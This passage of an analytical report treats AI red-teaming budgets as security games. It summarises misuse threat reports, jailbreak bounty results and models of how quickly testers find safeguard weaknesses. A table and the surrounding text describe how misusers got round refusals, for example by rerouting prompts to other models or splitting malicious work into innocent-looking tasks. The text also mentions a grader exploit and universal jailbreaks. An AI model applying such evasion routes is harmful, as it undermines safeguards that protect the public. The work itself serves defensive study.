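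To counter this, they have the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for turning what it has learned into a plan. For example, whenever equal coverage looks best from the data, the defender could lower the coverage of B from 0.50 to 0.49. An attacker pretending to value the targets equally would then have to attack B to remain convincing. It would gain only 0.51 from this particular deception, compared with 0.75 from behaving honestly.

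If the defender can list the possible types of attacker, a fast algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case ratio between the defender's actual payoff and its payoff against honest attackers. Without such a list, Gan and colleagues propose a rule borrowed from quantal response. When several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the defender makes small adjustments that steer the attacker to one of them at random, usually one that is good for the defender, so an attacker who lies can no longer count on getting the target that made the lie worthwhile.

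In simulations with randomly generated attackers, the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation. It lost much more when the possible types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type could then convincingly imitate that attacker. The best policy recovered most of that loss.

Manipulating an AI developer's data would be harder in some categories than in others. Fraud attempts come from many people who don't coordinate, and a fraudster who held back to distort the statistics would lose income while rivals benefited. A state-backed group is more patient, and AI agents could help it flood one category with crude attempts so that testers neglect another. Without solving Gan and colleagues' game, a developer can limit the damage by guaranteeing each serious category a minimum amount of testing and capping how much recorded attempts can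 shift the remaining effort.

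## Can one model hold several kinds of attacker?

Smugglers, petty criminals and terrorists may all try to get past the same airport checkpoint. They want different things and would do different amounts of damage, so a plan that works against one may leave an opening for another. ARMOR handles this with a Bayesian security game, in which the defender doesn't know which type of attacker will come but can assign a probability to each.

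### One plan for several attacker types

Each attacker type has its own payoffs and a prior probability, which is the defender's estimate of how likely that type is to be the one attacking. All the types see the same coverage plan, and each picks the target it likes best. The defender looks for the plan with the best average result, weighting each type's result by its prior. In symbols, the defender chooses the coverage *c* that maximises

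Σ_k p_k · U_k(t_k(c))

where p_k is the prior probability of type *k*, t_k(c) is that type's favourite target under the plan, and U_k is the defender's expected payoff when that type attacks there.

Pita and colleagues give the example of an airport that has a 20% chance of facing a well-financed, hard-core attacker and an 80% chance of facing an amateur. Suppose a plan would lose 50 against the hard-core attacker and 2 against the amateur. Its weighted loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6, and the rarer attacker accounts for 10 of that.

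Some types of attacker can also decide not to attack. In one of Pita and colleagues' simulations, one of the two types stopped attacking once the police had two checkpoints, so a third checkpoint helped only against the other type.

The guard-and-thief example shows how much the priors matter. The thief can still gain 3 behind the front door or 1 behind the side door, but the intruder might now be a vandal, who cares only about the side room and would do damage worth 2 there. Moving the guard towards the front by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.03 if the intruder is the thief and raises it by 0.02 if it is the vandal. This holds until the guard spends three-quarters of the time at the front, after which the thief prefers the side door and moving the guard further raises the loss from either intruder. The best plan is therefore to spend three-quarters of the time at the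 front if the probability of a thief is above 40%, whether it is 45% or 95%, and to always watch the side if it is below 40%.

ARMOR's plans were stable too, probably for a similar reason. The chance of using each pair of checkpoints barely changed when Pita and colleagues varied the probability of one attacker type from 10% to 90%. This is encouraging for a developer that can only guess who will try to misuse its model. But the guard's plan flips completely at 40%, so a rough guess is good enough only if it is far from such a threshold.

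Computing the plan is hard because the defender has to work out every type's choice at once. With a single type, one linear program for each target is enough. For the airport's dog patrols, each type could attack one of seven terminals or stay away, which gives eight options. Four types have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of choices, and ten would have more than a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

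ARMOR's solver, called DOBSS, avoids listing the combinations. It gives each type a yes-or-no variable for each option and requires that exactly one option be chosen, and that it be at least as good for that type as any other. Standard optimisation software then searches for the best plan. On a week of dog-patrol data, with 784 possible deployments, DOBSS handled four types within 80 seconds. An older method that listed the combinations couldn't handle more than two types in 20 minutes. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an AI developer, which doesn't need a new plan every day.

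The Bayesian game has one attacker of unknown type, whereas a developer faces thousands of misusers at once. The game still applies if the attackers act independently, don't affect one another's success and do damage that adds up. The defender can then replace each type's prior with the expected number of attackers of that type. This multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the best plan stays the same. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar case in Los Angeles, where fare patrols dealt with a large share of passengers who might consider not paying.

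The shortcut fails if attackers interfere with each other, or if a second attack on the same target does no further damage. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) study games with several independent attackers in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Attackers*.

### Why the Los Angeles Metro needed three games

A Bayesian game lets attackers differ in what they want, but they must all have the same targets and the same kind of choice. Delle Fave and colleagues, who designed the Los Angeles Metro's patrol scheduler, MOPSS, found this too restrictive to cover fare evaders, terrorists and other criminals together. They concluded that a multi-objective game, which scores a single plan separately against each threat, would not fit them all either.

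| | Fare evasion | Terrorism | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Passenger on a regular journey | Planner who studies the line first | Opportunist who roams the line |
| Attacker's choice | Whether to pay | Which level of which station to attack | Where to go next, and whether to strike there |
| Number of attacks | Many, by many people | One | Possibly several before leaving |
| Defender's choice | Checks on trains and in stations | Routes for teams that may work together | Officers' moves between stations |

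The fare game is Bayesian. Each type is a group of passengers who make the same daily journey, weighted by ridership. Bayesian types therefore worked well for differences within one threat but not between threats.

The crime game also allows for substitution, an attacker's move to another target when the first becomes better protected. Its criminals favour stations with many past crimes but react to the officers they see. Two of the 14 stations in the field test stood out for their high crime figures. MOPSS gave high coverage to both and to their neighbours, because it predicted that criminals would avoid the two hot spots and move to nearby stations. But its criminals can move only between stations. MOPSS doesn't model pickpockets becoming terrorists when picking pockets gets harder, and there is little reason it should.

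This leaves open how many officers each threat should get. Each of the three games takes the number of officers, the starting time and the length of the patrol as inputs, so the sheriff's department has to divide its officers among the threats first.

An AI developer has the same problem. Its cyber team might have an excellent model of ransomware gangs and its fraud team an excellent model of scammers, but neither model would show how many engineers each team should have.

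Dividing effort among categories is a game only if attackers respond by changing category. If scammers remain scammers whatever the developer does, the developer can use a frequency-based allocation, which treats each category's share of attacks as fixed and puts hours where they prevent the most expected harm. Better fraud safeguards may still persuade some scammers to give up, but this reduces harm from fraud without increasing the risk from biology. If attackers can choose any category, the developer needs a worst-case allocation, which minimises the maximum harm such an attacker can cause.

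### How often do attackers switch?

The best-known evidence from terrorism concerns airport metal detectors, which the United States required from January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method allowed a change in one kind of attack to affect the others. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations rose.

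Criminologists have found a weaker pattern for ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Some crime moved to other places, times, targets or methods in 26% of 574 observations, an effect called displacement. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which is called diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

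The 26% is the share of observations that showed displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many misusers would switch. But it is evidence against assuming that all of them would.

Neither body of evidence transfers directly to AI, because when a safeguard stops a misuser, they can switch in several ways. They can switch category by taking up a different kind of harm, as when a scammer turns to ransomware. They can switch method by keeping the same aim but asking differently, for instance by splitting a job into innocent-looking pieces. They can also switch provider by taking the request to another company, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

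A game across harm categories is needed only to model category switching. Method switching is for the testers within each category to handle, and provider switching limits how much harm a safeguard can prevent. The metal-detector result is closer to a switch of method than of category, because hostage-takers who gave up hijacking still took hostages for political ends.

Some switches are also harder than others. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn it, whereas a misuser can paste a refused prompt into another chatbot in seconds. Moving from romance scams to virology requires new knowledge, equipment and, above all, a reason to want a pathogen. Crime studies therefore probably understate how readily misusers change provider, and they are a poor guide to how often misusers change category.

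### Who misuses AI?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. The people involved belong to several attacker populations, meaning groups whose members share similar aims, skills and resources.

Some worked for states or appeared to, and used Claude to break into government networks, follow dissidents and write propaganda. Their skills varied widely. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage team were undergraduates, while a contractor in Mali used Claude for most of the engineering on software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, adds Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used invented journalists and a think tank as fronts.

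Others wanted money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, had AI agents search for passwords and copy databases. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. In two weeks, those personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, with separate departments for finding victims and talking to them. A second operation posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and the FBI has issued public warnings about it. Scam workers mostly needed translation and convincing messages, not technical help.

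The biology cases are harder to classify because they involve working scientists, some on state-funded projects, whose research could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm. The report also covers Chinese AI companies that copied Claude's abilities into their own models, and weapons engineers, including a cell in northern Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

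Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which is mainly about hacking, describes a shift from attackers' early experiments with AI to use on an industrial scale. Google also identified an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw widely, with an exploit that Google believes AI helped develop.

Skill is becoming a poor way to tell these populations apart. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous actors stood out by how they organised AI to carry out an attack, rather than by technical ability. If lack of skill is what keeps a scammer out of hacking, a capable model could make switching easier in future by removing that obstacle.

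### What happened when safeguards got in the way

The two companies' accounts describe several actors who continued after encountering a safeguard. The last case below comes from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Actor | Obstacle | Next step | Kind of switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virologists in unsupported regions | Claude's refusals | Sent the refused prompts to a competitor's model | Provider |
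| Bird flu researcher | Biology filters on stronger Claude models | Used two of the weakest Claude models | Model, same provider |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company collecting examples of hacking skill | Fable's cyber safeguards | Moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model | Model and provider |
| Iranian malware developer | Refusal of nine in ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into small web-development tasks | Method |
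| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Refusal to name real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources | Method |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT's refusal to plan a smear campaign | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT | Probably provider |

Each of these actors responded by looking for another way to achieve the same aim, rather than by taking up a different category of harm.

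Zhipu is the clearest case of a choice based on safeguards, since Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching models specifically because they judged the new model's safeguards to be weaker. The bird flu case shows that misuse can also move to a developer's own older models. Anthropic estimates that these older models helped the researcher much less than its best ones would have, so the safeguards were useful even though the researcher continued.

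Some groups work in more than one category. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole login details and ran a shop for stolen payment cards. An Iranian-linked account collected information for targeting American warships and designed software for domestic mass surveillance. Such groups could shift their effort to another category if one became harder, but in these cases they did both at the same time.

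A Russian-speaking criminal came closer to substitution. After attacking hotel-booking and financial companies, this person tried similar techniques on about 30 companies in the AI industry in roughly four days. This was a change of victims within cybercrime, apparently prompted by the value of stolen access to AI models rather than by better security at hotels.

Attackers often use several providers even when none has refused a request. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) had already noted that more and more of the actors OpenAI banned seemed to use several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. The Chinese operation behind the smear campaign ran the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. The Malian surveillance system also runs on local models, and it kept working after the contractor's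 account was banned.

### What the threat reports miss

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. All of these turn up more misuse where the company is already looking. Anthropic also says that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Five biology cases and one detailed scam case therefore don't mean that biological misuse is five times as common as fraud, and a developer shouldn't use such counts as priors.

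The bias especially affects evidence of switching, because a provider usually can't see what users do after they leave for another one. OpenAI learned that the smear campaign had gone ahead only because the same user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. Anthropic could see how the virology platform rerouted refused prompts partly because Claude wrote much of the code. More careful actors would not have left these traces, so provider switching is probably more common than the reports suggest.

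Category switching is easy to miss as well. Someone who opens a new account for a new kind of misuse looks like a new person unless investigators can link the two accounts. But people who give up after one refusal rarely make an interesting case study, so misusers seem more persistent in published cases than they are in general.

Apart from one case of copying by another AI company, all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved models with weaker safeguards than Fable's. This pattern is also ambiguous. Misusers may have avoided Fable because of its safeguards, but it was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse of it.

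### Which categories belong in the same game?

The evidence is too limited to estimate how many misusers would switch categories, but it gives little support to a single game in which every attacker chooses among fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A more realistic model would group categories that the same people could plausibly move between, because the categories serve the same aim and require skills that the attacker has or can get from AI.

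Fraud and financially motivated hacking pass this test because both bring in money, and some criminals already do both. Propaganda, surveillance and hacking belong together for a state agency that wants to silence critics. Biological weapons mostly fall outside these groups, although terrorists set on mass casualties might compare them with chemical weapons or explosives. Cybersecurity appears in two of the groups, so its safeguards have to withstand both criminals and states. A Bayesian game is designed to model attackers like these, whose payoffs differ.

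Within each group, a developer should worry about leaving one category easier to attack than the others. Between groups, it can treat the division of effort as an ordinary budget problem and compare how much harm an extra hour of red-teaming would prevent in each. Some uncertainty will remain, since even a minority of attackers who switch categories can matter if the harm in the neglected category is large enough.

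Developers could reduce this uncertainty with records they already have. After a refusal or a ban, they could check whether the same account, or a new one with the same payment details or network address, returns with a request in another category. Staggering changes to safeguards, which already helps to estimate λ, would also show whether attempts rise in other categories. Companies would have to pool these records to see attackers moving between providers. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some findings with other companies.

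Misusers can switch to another provider's model, and this affects the red-teaming budget even if nobody changes category. If a developer's model would give a misuser 10 units of uplift and the best unprotected alternative would give 7, a perfect safeguard prevents only 3 units of harm, because the misuser can get the rest elsewhere. An hour of red teaming is therefore worth more in categories where the developer's model is far ahead, as it may be in finding new software flaws, than in those where an older open-weight model would do, as in translating a scammer's messages.

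This reasoning is risky when the alternative is another company's model. Each developer could neglect a category because misusers can go to its competitors, and then none of them would protect it. An open-weight model that is already public is a more reliable baseline, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies.

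## What does an hour of red-teaming buy?

An hour of patrol protects an airport terminal for that hour even if nobody attacks, but an hour of red teaming protects people only once a tester finds a weakness and an engineer fixes it. The fix can then stop every later attacker who tries the same thing, or it can fail the following week. To compare an hour on biology with an hour on fraud, a developer needs to know how quickly testers find serious weaknesses in each category and how many of the fixes keep working.

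### From search to lasting fix

Red teaming reduces harm only if testers search in the right place, recognise the weaknesses they find, and report them to engineers who can fix them. The fixes must also last in later versions of the model. Developers check this with regression tests, which repeat old attacks on new versions.

The choice of test questions can skew the results of a search. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paid outside testers to try to make a Claude model guarded by classifiers answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Testers got answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. A team that had tried only the hardest question would have thought the safeguards much stronger than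 they were.

Testers also need a reliable way to tell a dangerous answer from a merely long one. Sharma and colleagues used a language model as the grader and concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grader instead of defeating the safeguards. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The error let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

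Repairs are harder to observe from outside. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones reported to it, but the institute expected to find similar methods with more testing, so a fix for one jailbreak may not stop others like it.

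A repair also has to leave the product usable. The safeguards in Sharma and colleagues' bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the safeguards' success in the bounty is weak evidence of what a commercial model could withstand. A later version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

A new model can lose protection that earlier testing had gained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on the most severe biology prompts, tested without the model's outer safeguards. GPT-5.5 responded safely to 95.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to 94.3%. Unsafe responses therefore rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%. The share of harmless biology requests handled without needless refusal also rose, from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI had adjusted the training for both kinds of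 request, and a change that helps legitimate biologists can easily weaken some of the earlier protection.

### The simplest model

Suppose a harm category has exactly one serious weakness. Testers find it at a constant rate *k* per hour, and engineers then fix it at once and for good. In a short period of length *h*/*n*, the chance of finding it is about *kh*/*n*, so the chance that it survives *n* such periods is (1 − *kh*/*n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

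exp(−*kh*)

which is the chance that the weakness remains after *h* hours. The average search takes 1/*k* hours, and every 0.69/*k* hours of testing halves the chance that the weakness is still there.

The next hour of testing lowers that chance by about *k* · exp(−*kh*). The table shows what this means for weaknesses that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to find.

| *k* per hour | Average search | Reduction from the first hour | Chance it remains after 100 hours | Reduction from the next hour |
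|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 9.5 points | 0.005% | 0.0004 points |
| 0.01 | 100 hours | 1.0 point | 37% | 0.37 points |
| 0.001 | 1,000 hours | 0.1 points | 90% | 0.09 points |

The first hour achieves most where the weakness is easiest to find. After 100 hours in each category, the next hour achieves most in the middle row, because testers have almost certainly found the easy weakness and still have little chance of finding the hard one. A developer would multiply each reduction by the harm the weakness could cause to get the harm prevented.

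If only a share *r* of discoveries leads to a fix that holds, the chance that the weakness remains is 1 − *r*(1 − exp(−*kh*)), which cannot fall below 1 − *r* however long the testing lasts. With *k* = 0.01, 200 hours and *r* = 0.8, the chance is 31%. Doubling the testing to 400 hours lowers it to 21%, and raising *r* to 0.9 without extra testing lowers it to 22%. A developer whose fixes often fail may therefore gain about as much from better engineering as from twice as much testing.

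Real systems have many weaknesses, and an attacker may need only one. If testing has a 90% chance of removing each of 20 weaknesses, two remain on average, and the chance that none remains is only 12%. Returns also decline as testers find the easy weaknesses. If ten weaknesses have *k* = 0.1 and ten have *k* = 0.001, the first 50 hours of testing would uncover about 10.4 of them, and the next 50 hours about 0.5. A developer that extrapolated from the early rate of discovery would badly overestimate what more testing could find. The drop in discoveries wouldn't mean the system was safe either, because about nine of the ten hard weaknesses would remain.

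New versions restart part of the search. If 200 hours have cut the chance of a weakness to 14%, and an update has a 10% chance of reopening one that engineers had closed, the chance rises to 22%. New abilities can also create weaknesses that no earlier test could have found. Updates can also help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Either way, hours spent on an old version lose some of their value, and developers need to keep testing a category to stay equally confident in its safety.

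### How long do testers take?

Most published measurements count universal jailbreaks, because a single improper answer rarely gets an attacker far. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with several steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because it works across questions.

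UK AISI has found a jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the older model, but over seven hours and a new attack for the newer one. The gap between harm categories can be as wide. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

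Each of these times is based on a single discovery, so they are noisy. If *k* is constant, one search of seven hours is compatible with an average of 2 to about 280 hours. The evidence that the newer model is harder to break is stronger than the evidence for how much harder it is. If the two models had been equally hard to break, the newer one would have taken at least 42 times as long only about 2% of the time.

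UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. These findings give some support to the idea that effort improves protection, but they don't separate the effect of testing from that of building more safeguards.

Anthropic's exercises involved far more people. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Under the simple model, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one if *k* had been one per 1,600 hours. The result makes a much higher *k* unlikely for those testers, but it doesn't show that *k* was zero.

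A public demonstration soon afterwards did produce a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, and Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the earlier bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Conditions also differed, because participants in the demonstration got quick automatic feedback on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the exercise measured the search for jailbreaks but not the repair of them.

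The timing of successes in the demonstration would be unlikely if *k* were constant. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four people did so in the last two. If the chance of success had been the same every day, the probability of all four successes falling in those two days would have been less than 1%. Testers were presumably learning how the safeguards worked. The return to an hour of testing may therefore rise at first as people learn, then fall as the easy weaknesses run out. A developer that moves its testers between categories every few days could lose their most productive hours.

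*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of Anthropic's safeguards against the same kinds of weapons. The paper counts a weakness as high-risk if one jailbreak gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Safeguards | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
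| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The trend is towards less vulnerable systems, but the counts are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the exercise along the way, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers practice material. All of these changes should have helped testers find more.

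Hours of testing in these reports can mean the time spent by one successful tester or by all testers together. The first figure leaves out the time of everyone who searched and found nothing. The person who found the newest system's one high-risk weakness reported 30 hours of work, while all the testers together spent about 1,736. At the group's average rate, a developer that budgeted 30 hours would have had only about a 2% chance of finding that weakness.

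The rate also depends on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An estimate of *k* from one group of testers could therefore be far too low for more skilled attackers.

### Time to first failure

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can measure *k* without assuming that it is constant. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated attacks on AI agents. The survival function is the probability that an agent withstands the first *s* attack plans. The hazard is the probability that the next plan succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. If the hazard is constant, survival falls exponentially, as in the simple model.

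If ten plans fail, the method correctly records only that the agent withstood at least ten, not that it is safe. Talokar and colleagues tested five models on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways (176 prompts in all), with up to ten plans per prompt. The average degree of task completion ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 73% for Qwen3-Next.

Cutting the budget from ten plans to five lowered these scores by only 9.4% on average, which suggests that returns declined quickly. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, though, so they aren't a direct count of new weaknesses.

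Hazards can also be compared between conditions, such as languages. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. A developer could compare fraud with cybersecurity in the same way to learn how much faster red-teamers find weaknesses in one than in the other. It would need to record every unsuccessful attempt as well as the reports that earned a reward.

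### Forecasting from small tests

After release, attackers have far more hours than testers had, so the most troublesome weaknesses are those slightly too hard for testers to find reliably in the time they have. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a category and attackers of equal skill later spend 100,000. A weakness with *k* = 0.01 will almost certainly be gone before release. Testers have a 37% chance of missing one with *k* = 0.001, and attackers will then almost certainly find it.

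In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures before anyone sees them. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses a hundred times may still succeed on a later attempt. The researchers measure each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on one attempt. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest *p*.

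To predict the highest *p* in a larger set of prompts, they convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. Using 900 prompts, they predicted the highest *p* among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

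The researchers then used the forecasts to allocate computing power. An automated red team could generate its prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10 to 100 times the cost per prompt. After a trial of 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, the researchers forecast which one would find the more dangerous prompt for the same total cost. Over 223 settings, the forecast was right 63% of the time, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet improved faster with each extra prompt, but the forecast correctly favored Haiku because it could generate ten times as many prompts for the same cost.

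This is a modest gain over a crude rule, but the forecast did best when a mistake would have mattered most. The experiment compared two ways of attacking the same target, not two harm categories. A developer could extend this by running a small trial in each category and forecasting where more computing power would uncover the most. But the forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. The forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding where to direct an automated search next than for predicting what a determined group will achieve.

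### When one weakness opens several categories

Harm categories share a model, its software and some of its safeguards, so they are not independent targets. OpenAI uses a common monitor design for biology and cybersecurity in all three GPT-5.6 models. A flaw in that design could expose both fields, and fixing it could protect both.

The measurements above give little evidence of how often this happens. In Anthropic's tests, "universal" means that a jailbreak works on most questions within one field, and nobody reported whether the same jailbreaks also worked for fraud or hacking. Davies's talk suggests that sharing is only partial, because biology took five hours and the other categories took 10 minutes, so whatever opened those categories was evidently not enough for biology. UK AISI explains that companies build some monitors for a single category, which leaves the other categories easier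 to attack.

For a weakness shared across categories, the total number of hours matters more than how they are divided. Suppose a developer spends 100 hours on each of three categories, and *k* is 0.01 throughout. A weakness confined to one category has a 37% chance of surviving. If testers could find the weakness equally well from any of the three, all 300 hours count towards finding it, and its chance of surviving is 5%. Moving hours from fraud to biology would not change that 5%. If shared weaknesses are quicker to find through fraud, where answers are easier to check and experts less scarce, some fraud testing is an efficient way to protect biology.

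Economists who study system reliability use three simple rules for how separate efforts combine, and each fits a different part of this problem.

| Rule | Overall protection depends on | Where it fits red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Several teams searching for the same shared weakness |
| Weakest link | The lowest level of protection | Several routes to the same harm, such as a chat product and an older model |
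| Best shot | The highest level of protection | Several layers, each of which an attacker must get past |

Under the weakest-link rule, an hour spent on anything but the easiest route is wasted until that route is as hard as the next easiest. Sharma and colleagues saw testers take the easiest route by attacking the grader instead of the classifiers. Moving effort to the harm category that is easiest to jailbreak would make sense only if the same attackers would accept any category, or if the weak one gave access to the others.

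Layers rarely follow the best-shot rule exactly, because a weaker layer can catch what a stronger one misses. On a sample of prompts from Sharma and colleagues' bounty, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals, 2% after adding a classifier to screen the questions, and 0.5% after adding another to screen the answers. Layers help most when they fail on different attacks, so OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

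Whether to spend an hour testing a shared safeguard or a category-specific one depends on how much harm each helps prevent and how quickly testers find its weaknesses. Suppose an attacker must defeat both a shared layer and a layer specific to the category, and each layer has one weakness. If the shared layer failed, the expected harm would be 6 units in biology, 3 in cybersecurity and 1 in fraud. An hour on the shared layer then lowers the risk of all 10 units of harm, while an hour on the biology layer lowers the risk of only 6. Testing the biology layer is better only if testers find its weaknesses more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast as shared ones.

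Developers should therefore usually test shared safeguards first, until they have found the easy flaws. Specialist testing becomes the better use of an hour when a category accounts for most of the possible harm, or when its own safeguards are new and have had little testing. Biology often meets the first condition. It also needs a separate layer of safeguards as a backup, because a developer that relied on shared safeguards alone could lose protection in every category at once.

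### What testing adds to a release decision

Coverage in a security game measures only how well a target is protected. From red teaming, a developer also learns how much danger remains, even when testers find nothing. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the testers were good enough to have found a weakness that was there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a category has a serious weakness, which testers would find at a rate of 0.01 per hour. After 200 hours without a find, that chance falls to 12%. If the rate were 0.001 per hour, the chance would fall only to 45%.

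This kind of information is most useful while the developer can still act on it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. OpenAI let UK AISI switch off some of its biology safeguards during testing so the testers could probe individual parts. An hour of such testing can reveal a weak layer hidden by a stronger one, although an attacker could not yet exploit it.

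The results can lead a developer to delay a model, restrict who may use it or add monitoring. For GPT-5.6, an internal report on the safeguards informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company decided that the protections were sufficient for general release, although UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI planned to continue automated red teaming after launch. Testing can improve such a decision only if some possible result would change it. A developer that intends to release the model whatever the testers find still benefits from fixing the problems they report, but it should not count the information as a further benefit.

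## Where would the payoffs and attack probabilities come from?

A weakness in the biology safeguards and one in the fraud safeguards may take testers equally long to find. They could still differ enormously in how much harm they lead to and how many people would try to use them. To compare the two, a developer would have to estimate several things for each harm category:

- severity, the harm from one successful attack;
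- uplift from the model;
- the attacker's gain from success;
- the attacker's costs, such as time, equipment and the risk of arrest;
- the number of attempts, or a model of attackers' choices that produces this number.

No allocation rule needs all of these. A frequency-based allocation uses severity, uplift and the number of attempts. A worst-case allocation does not need the number of attempts. A security game needs the attacker's gains and costs to predict which category the attacker will choose.

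### Why the attacker's values matter

A zero-sum game needs only one set of payoff estimates, because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Sinha and colleagues treat such games as a special case, and AI misuse rarely fits it. For example, a scammer gains nothing from an epidemic, though the developer would count it as a serious loss.

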